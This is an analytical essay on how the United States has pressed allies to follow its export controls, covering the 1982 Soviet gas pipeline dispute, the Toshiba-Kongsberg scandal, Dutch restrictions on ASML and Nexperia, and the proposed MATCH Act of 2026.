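In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing a 3,000-mile pipeline from the Urengoi gas field in Siberia to Western Europe. It would carry 40 billion cubic metres a year, tripling Soviet gas exports to the region. West Germany and France agreed to buy about half of this between them, and their banks lent the Soviets money to buy European equipment. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the allies' dispute over the project. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the earnings on Western technology. The Europeans wanted to rely less on OPEC oil. They were also in a recession and wanted the Soviet orders, which might reach $10–15 billion for this and other pipelines.

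On 13 December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law. Reagan held Moscow responsible, and from 30 December he banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer ship $175 million of rotors and other parts for the pipeline's compressors. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a General Electric licence to make the same rotors, and Japan let Komatsu sell pipe-laying machines like those the ban had stopped the American firm Caterpillar from supplying. West Germany had promised not to undermine the American measures, but in January its economics minister said the promise covered only new contracts in which an American firm was the main contractor. That excluded the German compressor order.

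Reagan tried to close these gaps on 18 June 1982 by extending the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations* (Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, 1983) explains that a foreign company paying an American firm for know-how now needed Washington's permission to sell the Soviets equipment made with it, even if the company had acquired the know-how years before. Today's foreign direct product rule rests on the same principle. Reagan applied it to contracts that companies had already signed. John Brown Engineering in Scotland had no American connection except its licence from General Electric. Nuovo Pignone, owned by the Italian state, had a similar licence.

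The European Community protested formally on 12 August. Its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) argued that international law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its own nationals, and that neither principle justified the American rule. A company's nationality, it said, depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not on who owns its shares. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality," the Community added, so using an American design did not make a company in Glasgow subject to American law. It also argued that Washington could not claim self-defence, because it had issued the rule under its foreign policy powers, not its national security powers. The Community pointed out that American law forbade American companies to take part in foreign boycotts, while Washington was now forcing European companies to join an American one.

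Governments backed the legal argument with orders and public statements. France told its companies on 22 July to honour their contracts. On 3 August Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, ordered four companies, including John Brown, to do the same. He used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which Parliament had passed largely to resist American competition law. Two more British orders followed in September. Italy declared that the contracts would stand, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany said much the same.

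Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Dallas company, was in the hardest position. Its American parent told it to stop work on compressors for the Soviets. The French government then requisitioned its services under a 1959 law and ordered it to deliver. A federal judge in Washington refused to protect the company from American penalties. When a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors in late August, the Commerce Department cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a nationalised French firm, from all American goods, services and technology.

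In early September, Reagan softened the penalties on the advice of four senior officials to avoid a serious breach with the allies, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*. The next firms to ship, in Italy, Britain and West Germany, lost access only to American oil and gas equipment.

A Dutch court meanwhile ruled on the question that the diplomats were arguing about. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It refused to deliver them, arguing that the American rule was a force beyond its control. On 17 September 1982 the District Court in The Hague rejected this defence and ordered Sensor to perform the contract. The court found that the nationality principle did not appear to justify the American rule (Voetelink, 2022, *Limits on the Extraterritoriality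 of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*). The law report of *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982) shows that the case also raised American national interests and effects inside the United States as possible grounds for the rule, but neither changed the outcome.

Voetelink calls Sensor the only recorded court case on the pipeline rules. It is a weak precedent because it came from a court of first instance and Washington withdrew the rules two months later. The ruling stopped a Dutch company from using American law as an excuse for breaking a contract, but it could not protect the company from American penalties, and Sensor still answered to its American owner.

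### What the allies gave in return

Reagan lifted the measures on 13 November 1982. In a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he presented this as the result of a new agreement among the industrial democracies. He said they would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. They would also strengthen existing controls on strategic goods and set up procedures to monitor lending to the Soviet Union and align their export credits.

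This was a small concession, since West Germany and France had already signed their gas contracts. When a reporter told Reagan that day, "They gave up pretty much nothing," he denied it, according to another transcript from the Reagan Library (1982). French officials dissociated their country from even this limited accord, and President François Mitterrand had ruled out any trade-off over the embargo, as The Press' *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982) reported.

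Reagan called the agreement more effective than the sanctions, both in public and in his diary four days before the announcement (Reagan, 1982, *Diary Entry*). But he gave up the leverage of the sanctions before negotiating most of what he wanted from the agreement. He told the British prime minister that he was lifting them in the "clear expectation" of joint policies within months (Reagan, 1982, *Reagan letter to Thatcher*). The White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), a secret directive of 29 November, lists what he hoped these policies would contain, including a promise to buy no Soviet gas beyond the first line of the pipeline.

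Reagan got some of what he wanted. CoCom held high-level meetings in 1983 and 1985, after which members tightened some of their licensing and enforcement, according to the National Academies. The allies conceded most in CoCom, where each member had a veto. The pipeline went ahead. The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years, while Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the embargo alone was unlikely to cause a significant one.

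In the compliance model, nearly every term favoured refusal. If Europe had given in, it would have lost jobs and its reputation as a reliable supplier. It would also have conceded that American law applied to American technology everywhere, which would have hurt it in every later dispute. The expected harm from refusing was small and shrinking, because Washington carried out its threat against only a handful of companies and then reduced the penalty. Washington had little to offer as a reward except more American coal, which Europe could not easily substitute for gas. The Europeans also refused together, so none of them had to face Washington alone.

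Drezner's theory fits the case less well. It predicts that a government will not threaten an ally when breaking off trade would hurt the ally only slightly more than itself, yet Reagan made the threat. His own sacrifice was also not very convincing, because he had ended the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union the year before. He was asking European manufacturers to give up Soviet orders while American farmers could sell grain to the Soviets. On Martin's account, a leading state that spares itself should have more trouble getting others to cooperate.

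### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 Soviet buyers approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, for equipment to cut very quiet submarine propellers, which no CoCom member could legally sell. Toshiba Machine worked with Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, to disguise the sale. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines, two storeys high and able to shape propellers 30 feet across, for $17.4 million. It told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler, permitted model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and labelled them spare parts. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an inquiry by lawyers later found that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had authorised the deal.

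When a whistleblower wrote to CoCom in 1985, the Japanese ministry initially accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. Japan acted quickly once the United States pressed the matter. Police searched the company on 30 April 1987 and arrested two executives on 27 May (WordDisk, *Toshiba Kongsberg scandal*). In July the Japanese trade minister, Hajime Tamura, flew to Washington to calm Congress and found the atmosphere "extremely severe" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Legislators wanted to ban Toshiba's televisions, computers and other goods from the American market for two to five years. *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?* (Conboy, 1987) notes that the House had already voted to stop sales of Toshiba products on military bases.

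Reagan's administration resisted. In a message to Congress that September (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan argued that the leakage of technology was a broader problem than these two firms. In a paper from the same month, held in the CIA's files (1987), the administration stressed that Japan and Norway had strengthened their national laws. Norway published the results of a seven-month inquiry, partly to head off punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The inquiry found that Kongsberg had sold most of its control units to other European countries, and that firms there had sent them on to the Soviet Union attached to other machines. A year after the scandal broke, the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that Japanese officials had sharply tightened enforcement and that companies had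 grown nervous about breaking the rules.

American pressure worked in the Toshiba case after failing over the pipeline five years earlier, partly because of the size of the threat. Toshiba's sales in the United States ran to billions of dollars a year, against a $17.4 million contract that the Soviets had already paid for, so a ban would have hurt. The demand was also much easier to meet. Washington asked Japan and Norway to enforce rules they had already agreed to, against companies that had lied to their own ministries. The pipeline contracts were lawful in Europe and had government backing, so Lord Cockfield could defend John Brown in a way that no minister in Tokyo or Oslo could defend Toshiba Machine.

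The form of the threat also mattered. In 1982 Washington claimed the right to control what a Scottish factory sold to the Soviet Union. In 1987 Congress threatened to close the American market, which was under its own authority, so Japan could resent the ban without having to dispute America's right to impose it. Japan and Norway also had no support from other allies, which had no stake in protecting Toshiba and Kongsberg and some reason to fear quieter Soviet submarines. However, the Soviets had started making their submarines quieter before the firms' machines arrived, and the Pentagon's estimate of the damage was open to doubt.

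Congress punished the companies anyway. The trade act of August 1988 imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and on most federal contracts with their parent companies. Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to the American public.

That outcome exposes a gap in the compliance model, which assumes that an ally escapes harm once it complies. In the model's invented figures, an ally loses 5 by complying and an average of 6 by refusing. If an ally that complies still has a one-in-ten chance of suffering the full harm of 12, it loses an average of 6.2 by complying and should refuse. If it is sure to be punished but the punishment adds only 0.5 to its losses, it loses 5.5 and should still comply. Japan and Norway ended up nearer the second case, because the final sanctions were much narrower than the ones Congress had first proposed.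 A president negotiating with an ally cannot promise in advance that any penalty will be small, since Congress can pass its own penalties after the ally has done what the president asked.

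## How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML's sales to China, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 EUV machines already needed an export licence under rules that the European Union shares with other exporters, and that year the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a customer in China. ASML never shipped it. By April 2025 the Netherlands also required licences for some measuring equipment and for immersion machines, the DUV models that print finer circuits by passing light through water. American lobbying or rules came before each of these steps, and each time Dutch ministers gave security reasons of their own.

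### The EUV licence that lapsed

American defence officials met Dutch counterparts at the Netherlands embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. Reuters reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also lobbied the Dutch government. The Dutch let the licence lapse in mid-2019. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (April 2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, still credited the first Trump administration with this result.

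On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a framework for judging exports of chip technology and informed parliament in confidence. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher described it publicly two years later in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). The framework has three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership along with Western standards. Officials weigh each licence application against all three.

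### From American rules to Dutch ones

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In a letter of 1 December, Schreinemacher called these measures unilateral. They reached Dutch companies indirectly, through American subsidiaries and staff. She did not endorse the rules, but said the Dutch government was trying to clear up uncertainty for those companies and was discussing with Washington the unforeseen effects on fair competition.

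On 12 December 2022 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports of chip technology to China. Members of parliament asked what the cabinet had promised and what the country was getting in return. The Dutch government (2022) replied that its talks with partners were confidential and that there was no change of policy for the moment. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding but did not publish its text. TechHQ's *Chip war* presented the controls that followed as the Netherlands carrying out an American request.

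Schreinemacher announced those controls on 8 March 2023 in another letter to parliament (Dutch government, 2023). They covered the most advanced immersion machines and some equipment for depositing thin layers, where the Netherlands had a "unique and leading position". She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that replaced CoCom, and promised to submit proposals there. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so Russia could block a control that the United States and the Netherlands both wanted. CoCom had also required unanimity, which had protected its members from US pressure.

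The Netherlands used a national list, which European law permits for public security. Other EU members could copy the Dutch list under a clause that nobody had yet used, but Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few of them make such machines. The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published on 30 June, made the announced controls law from 1 September.

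Japan introduced its own controls at about the same time. On 31 March 2023 its trade ministry proposed requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the rule took effect on 23 July. It covered much more of the production process than the Dutch list, because Japanese companies make many more kinds of machine.

Neither government named China in its rule. When members of parliament asked why, Schreinemacher (2023) answered that Dutch export policy was neutral between countries. Few people in Beijing are likely to have believed this. Het Financieele Dagblad reported in March that China had warned the Dutch cabinet, and on 3 July, three days after the Dutch rule appeared, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, would require licences. The formally neutral rule still left the Dutch free to approve sales to China and let them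 present the policy as their own.

### Taking back the older machines

The Dutch export controls of 2023 covered ASML's immersion lithography machines from the NXT:2000i onward, but not two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to those two models by removing the minimum share of American content a machine needed to fall under them. For nearly a year, ASML needed an American licence to ship either model to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips.

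According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the Dutch government also withdrew, at the end of 2023, part of the company's licence to ship its newer NXT:2050i and 2100i models that year, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Press reports at the time traced the withdrawal to an American request.

On 6 September 2024 a new trade minister, Reinette Klever, added the two older models to the Dutch control list, which returned licensing decisions on them to The Hague. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), Klever cited security risks that had grown with the technology and said the measure was "not an export ban". Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described the move as taking back oversight and aligning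 Dutch and US policies. On the same day BIS published a rule on other advanced technologies whose title referred to controls "Implemented by International Partners", so the two governments had evidently coordinated.

By then, refusing would have gained the Dutch very little. The American licence requirement was already in force, and ASML was losing any sales Washington turned down. In the compliance model's terms, complying added almost no loss, and it gave the Dutch back the right to decide on those sales.

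The two systems still differed considerably. Two Californian Democrats, Lofgren and Padilla (2024), listed the gaps in a letter in August 2024. The United States refused licences by default for certain Chinese customers and uses, while its allies were much more lenient. No ally had an equivalent of the Entity List, the American register of foreign companies that suppliers may not serve without a licence, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan had named China a country of concern. The Dutch had also resisted American pressure over servicing. According to Fortune, this pressure concerned machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls took effect.

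### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment with two new rules. One covers the more advanced equipment going to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only when the buyer is a factory or company that BIS has marked on the Entity List. BIS explained that these Chinese factories and companies had kept buying foreign machines that depended on American technology.

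Both rules largely exempt the 33 listed countries. A listed country doesn't have to prove that its controls are equivalent to American ones, and the list includes Iceland and Bulgaria, so it was not simply a reward for Dutch-style controls. BIS justified the list by saying that these governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the legal power to control the equipment. But BIS left off South Korea, which belongs to one of those regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement. A South Korean toolmaker shipping from home to the marked Chinese buyers needs an American licence for one category of equipment, and only if Seoul doesn't control it. A Malaysian toolmaker needs one for a much longer list of equipment.

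The exemption can therefore work as both a reward and a threat. Suppose the Dutch government values its control over ASML's licences at 10, and the position of a toolmaking country without an exemption is worth 3. On 2 December the Dutch kept control of the licences, but Washington could now remove it by deleting one name from a list. If the Dutch put the chance of this at one in five, their control is worth 8, which is 5 more than the unexempted country's position and 2 less than it was worth on 1 December. Washington can cite the advantage of 5 to describe the exemption as a favour, and the Dutch can cite the loss of 2 to call it pressure. The loss is probably an overestimate, because Washington could have written such a rule at any time and press reports that summer had said it might.

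The Dutch still had some freedom to decide for themselves. After BIS added more Chinese factories to its restricted list, ASML said that its sales of DUV immersion machines to them would be affected only if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment, according to Evertiq's *ASML assess the impact from updated export restrictions*. The Dutch foreign ministry said that it shared American concerns and that every country made its own assessment. Six weeks later, the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) announced that some measuring and inspection equipment would need an export licence from 1 April 2025. The American rules of December had also tightened controls on such equipment.

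A week after that announcement, Prime Minister Dick Schoof told Bloomberg that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump (*Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). He added that the two countries "are aligned" on China.

### What ASML sold to China

ASML's Chinese sales increased greatly while these controls came in. The table covers new machines, not servicing. The last column is ASML's total multiplied by China's share, so its figures are approximate.

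| Year | ASML's system sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €15.4 billion | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | €21.9 billion | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | €24.5 billion | 33% | €8.1 billion |

The totals for the last two years come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the shares from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The earlier figures come from ASML's annual results.

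Chinese factories were buying older DUV machines that the Dutch rules did not restrict, and ASML was working through a backlog of Chinese orders. Some buyers were probably also stocking up before the next restriction. ASML has repeatedly expected this surge to end. In July 2025 it forecast a Chinese share of about 25% for the year, but the actual share was 33%, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). It then forecast about 20% for 2026.

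ASML might have grown more without the controls, but its Chinese business was nearly four times as large in 2025 as in 2022. Judging by ASML's sales, Schreinemacher kept her promise of precise measures that would avoid unnecessary disruption. Outsiders now have less evidence for judging whether the controls also slowed China much, because from 2025 the Dutch government leaves most of ASML's sales to China out of its published data on dual-use exports (goods with civilian and military uses), according to Techzine's *Netherlands excludes ASML sales to China from export data*.

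### Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, American pressure concerned the ownership of a Dutch company rather than its exports. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips, and each car uses hundreds of them. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, alongside the new equipment rules, but the listing did not cover Wingtech's subsidiaries at the time.

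On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. His order let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management for a year. On 1 October three of Nexperia's senior managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, to step in. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech, and a few days later put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

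The court's ruling, made public in mid-October, recorded what American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June. The officials considered it a problem that Nexperia's Chinese owner was still running the company, and said it would almost certainly have to replace him to qualify for an exemption. The United States had written a general rule that was about to harm a Dutch company, and had named the change that would spare it. That comes close to coercion. But the Dutch may have asked how Nexperia could get an exemption, in which case the Americans were also giving advice.

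The court had other grounds for suspending Zhang. The managers accused him of making Nexperia order up to $200 million of wafers from a factory he owned in Shanghai, when it needed well under half of that. Karremans denied acting under American pressure and said he had evidence that Zhang was moving technology and equipment to China. Even if he believed this, the American rule issued the day before he acted could have influenced his timing. The papers do establish that the Dutch government knew in June what the American government wanted, and had done it by October.

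China retaliated against the Dutch on 4 October by stopping Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its finished chips passed through a packaging plant in Dongguan in southern China. Carmakers had only a few weeks' stock. Volkswagen warned that it could not rule out stoppages, the German supplier Bosch cut working hours at its Salzgitter plant, and Honda reduced production in North America.

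Presidents Trump and Xi settled much of this when they met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year from 10 November, and China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Supplies did not return to normal, because Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were in dispute and the European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Zhang remained suspended, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

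This is a bad precedent for an ally deciding whether to go along with Washington next time. European industry suffered much of the harm from a dispute that an American rule had helped to start, and Washington then gave up the rule in a deal with Beijing.

### Coerced, or convinced?

In March 2023 the think tank CEPA argued that American pressure was working, and noted that Schreinemacher's three aims copied the strategy of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, almost word for word. But Sullivan set out that strategy in a speech in September 2022, and the Dutch cabinet had adopted its framework in December 2020, before Biden took office. The cabinet kept the 2020 text confidential, so outsiders have to take the government's word that the aims have not changed. By 2020 the Dutch had also heard two years of American argument about EUV. They had licensed the EUV sale in 2018, so it's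 hard to believe that they would have reached the same policy at the same time on their own.

The older DUV machines are the best evidence for coercion. Schreinemacher's 2023 list, which she called as precise as possible, left them out. Klever added them fourteen months after it appeared, once Washington had claimed authority over their licences. But between the two decisions, in the late summer of 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made without EUV machines, which showed how far a factory could get with DUV. It was therefore reasonable for Klever to cite technological advances, though she might not have acted on them without the American rule.

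The Dutch government restricted the machines that mattered most for advanced chips, kept the right to decide each case, and let ASML go on selling and maintaining the rest. It seems to have accepted the security argument for the best machines and wanted to act under its own law, while American pressure seems to have determined how soon it acted and how far it went. Had the Dutch simply yielded, they would probably also have given way on servicing, where Washington had asked openly and often. But they did not fully share the American assessment either, since Washington had to ask them to act.

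Dutch export rules gave ASML and Dutch ministers legal cover. ASML could point Chinese customers to a law that applied to all of them, and ministers could tell parliament that the Dutch government made the decisions. The rules also limited American officials, who could no longer complain that the Dutch had none and had to argue instead about gaps between the Dutch and American lists.

The January 2023 understanding would be the best test of whether the Dutch were coerced or agreed with Washington, but they have kept their talks with partners confidential. If American negotiators threatened that winter to extend US jurisdiction over ASML, the case that the 2023 controls were also coerced becomes much stronger. Those controls cost little, so the Dutch may have accepted them because of a weak threat or a modest conviction. Their response to a demand that cost ASML a large part of its €8 billion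 in Chinese sales would show much more about how far they agree with Washington.

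## The MATCH Act: a 150-day deadline for allies

By 2025 the Netherlands had met most American demands on chip tools, but it still decided each licence itself and let ASML service machines in China. In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced a bill that would remove much of that freedom. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American restrictions on China. American officials would then have to impose those restrictions on the machines of any ally that had not done so. Few threats between allies are this explicit, since the text specifies the demand, the harm and the date. As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill.

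### The timetable in the House bill

The countdown would start on the day the bill became law. The head of BIS and the secretary of state would carry out most of the bill's requirements, in coordination with the energy and defence departments. Within 60 days they would have to send Congress a list of equipment and a list of factories.

The equipment list would cover tools and parts that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern and lets the secretary of state add others. Officials would have to list some tools, including every DUV immersion machine, however old or imprecise. That requirement would cover the 1970i and 1980i models, which the Dutch have licensed case by case since 2024.

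The factory list would include advanced-chip plants in those countries. It would also include every plant of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever the plant makes. Plants of Chinese toolmakers, and of all these companies' joint-venture and research partners, would be listed too. Most plants that foreign companies already run in China, such as Samsung's and TSMC's, would be exempt.

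American diplomats would immediately start asking allies to refuse all licences of two kinds. The first kind covers selling or servicing listed equipment in China, except at the exempt plants. The second covers supplying or servicing anything subject to American law at a listed factory. Servicing includes remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. The Dutch could keep a law that names no country, because the bill accepts other policies "having the same practical effect", but they would have to turn down Chinese applications that they now judge one by one.

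After 90 days the officials would brief Congress on the talks, the countries that had not complied and the incentives that might persuade them. By day 150 they would have to certify that every supplier country had put the controls into force, or name those that had not. The United States would then claim jurisdiction over the named countries' equipment, refuse licences for servicing at listed factories and ban other exports to them.

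To make this possible, the bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero, so a single controlled American part would bring a scanner under American law. So would chips that American tools had probably helped to make. Officials could also restrict only the Dutch machine's components, for example by forbidding ASML's San Diego business to supply light sources for machines bound for China. The Dutch would find that harder to attack as extraterritorial, because the light sources come from California.

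Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, with the agreement of the defence and energy secretaries. They would also have to certify that an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.

If an ally complied later, officials could lift the American controls but would not have to. If they then concluded that the ally had materially weakened its own controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The act would expire after five years. ASML could do little to challenge these decisions in American courts, because the bill carries over a provision of the 2018 export control law that shields most of them from ordinary judicial review.

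The deadline would be tight even for a willing government. The Dutch controls that Schreinemacher announced on 8 March 2023 took effect 177 days later. Klever's January 2025 measure took effect in about eleven weeks, but it covered far less.

### Three versions of the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), from the bill's sponsor, Baumgartner, lengthened most of the deadlines. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, has the shorter ones.

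| | House bill as introduced | House committee version | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Account of the talks to Congress | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| Finding on whether allies have complied | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at listed factories | Refused | Licence needed, but no automatic refusal | Refused |
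| Expiry | 5 years | 5 years | None |

The versions also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under both House texts, American controls follow unless officials certify that every supplier country has complied. Under the Senate bill, they follow only if officials certify that a particular country has not adopted the controls, that diplomacy with it has failed, and that more delay would materially harm American security. A president who wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could have officials withhold that certification. The officials would miss a legal deadline, but no controls on ASML would follow automatically.

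The Senate bill is stricter in other ways. It has no expiry date, and it measures Chinese capability on the day the bill becomes law. A tool stays off the list only if, on that day, companies in the countries of concern can meet 75% of those countries' demand with machines that leading chipmakers elsewhere would accept. Reaching 75% later would not take a tool off the list, and DUV immersion machines would be listed regardless. The committee version drops the fixed date, so officials could remove other tools from the list as Chinese companies caught up.

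The committee also softened the refusal of export licences to a "presumption of denial", which leaves room for exceptions, and its version no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. But this version spells out more ways to reach foreign companies. One is to remove the exemption that spares toolmakers in 33 countries, including the Netherlands, from most American licence requirements. BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations under the new controls and the penalties for breaking them.

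Two other clauses protect American business. Officials may not use the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries, and the bill does not direct them to adopt controls that allies do not match. A Dutch minister could cite both as evidence that the bill is partly about commercial competition.

### From committee to the defence bill

FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, lists ten original cosponsors in the House, five from each party. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists 19 Republicans and nine Democrats. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch introduced the bill in the Senate with Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the minority leader. The House committee vote was 36 to 8, according to an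 unsigned web page, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*.

Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Baumgartner proposed this in June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). That month, Senate leaders planned to add the MATCH Act to their version, along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) noted that the administration had not yet taken a public position on any of them.

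Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed. Banks spoke that weekend as though the matter were settled, saying Ricketts's legislation was "baked into" the Senate bill (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

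IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act too broad and wanted changes first. Gallego said it might slip to 2027, although there was enough support for further restrictions on China. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill in a newly elected Congress, which would give allies more time to lobby.

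### The case for the deadline

According to the office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026), the bill would close "critical gaps" in existing controls. The most important gap is servicing. China has bought several years' worth of DUV machines, which a ban on new sales would not affect, but they need regular maintenance and parts. *Bolting the door* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that ending foreign servicing would "significantly degrade" China's immersion machines within about a year. Chinese factories may have stocked spare parts and trained their own engineers, so it could take longer. Even so, ending servicing is the only measure in the bill that could reduce the capacity China already has.

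Supporters also argue that the present rules are unfair to American toolmakers. The three largest earned about $19 billion in China in 2025, according to *Bolting the door*. If Washington stops them from selling a machine that a Japanese firm can still supply, China still gets the machine and only the American company loses. This is a good argument for etching and coating tools, where Lam Research and Applied Materials compete with Tokyo Electron. But no American company makes a rival to ASML's immersion lithography machines, so the case for restricting those has to rest on security.

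The bill's supporters can also say that Washington has tried persuasion since 2018. Like Drezner's grain exporters, each supplier does better if the others give up sales first, so talks alone may never be enough. A common deadline after which nobody can profit by holding out is a reasonable answer.

### The case against it

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding Dutch export rules. Its foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own, and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A Dutch minister could favour every one of the restrictions and still object that the United States could impose them without Dutch consent.

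ASML argues that the bill would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting ASML's sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from 13% before 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to figures in *Bolting the door*. These figures do not separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese subsidies, which began earlier and would continue if the controls ended. But a Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML will buy a worse domestic machine and help its maker improve it, which it would have little reason to do otherwise.

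The same page gives about 2030 as the earliest date for a Chinese equivalent of DUV immersion machines. If the House bill became law at the end of 2026, it would expire at the end of 2031. It could then hold China back for three or four years, but ASML would remain shut out of the Chinese market after China no longer needed its machines. The Senate bill has no expiry date, so ASML would stay shut out until Congress acted. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much military and AI capability China would otherwise gain in those three or four years, which ASML's finance chief is not well placed to judge.

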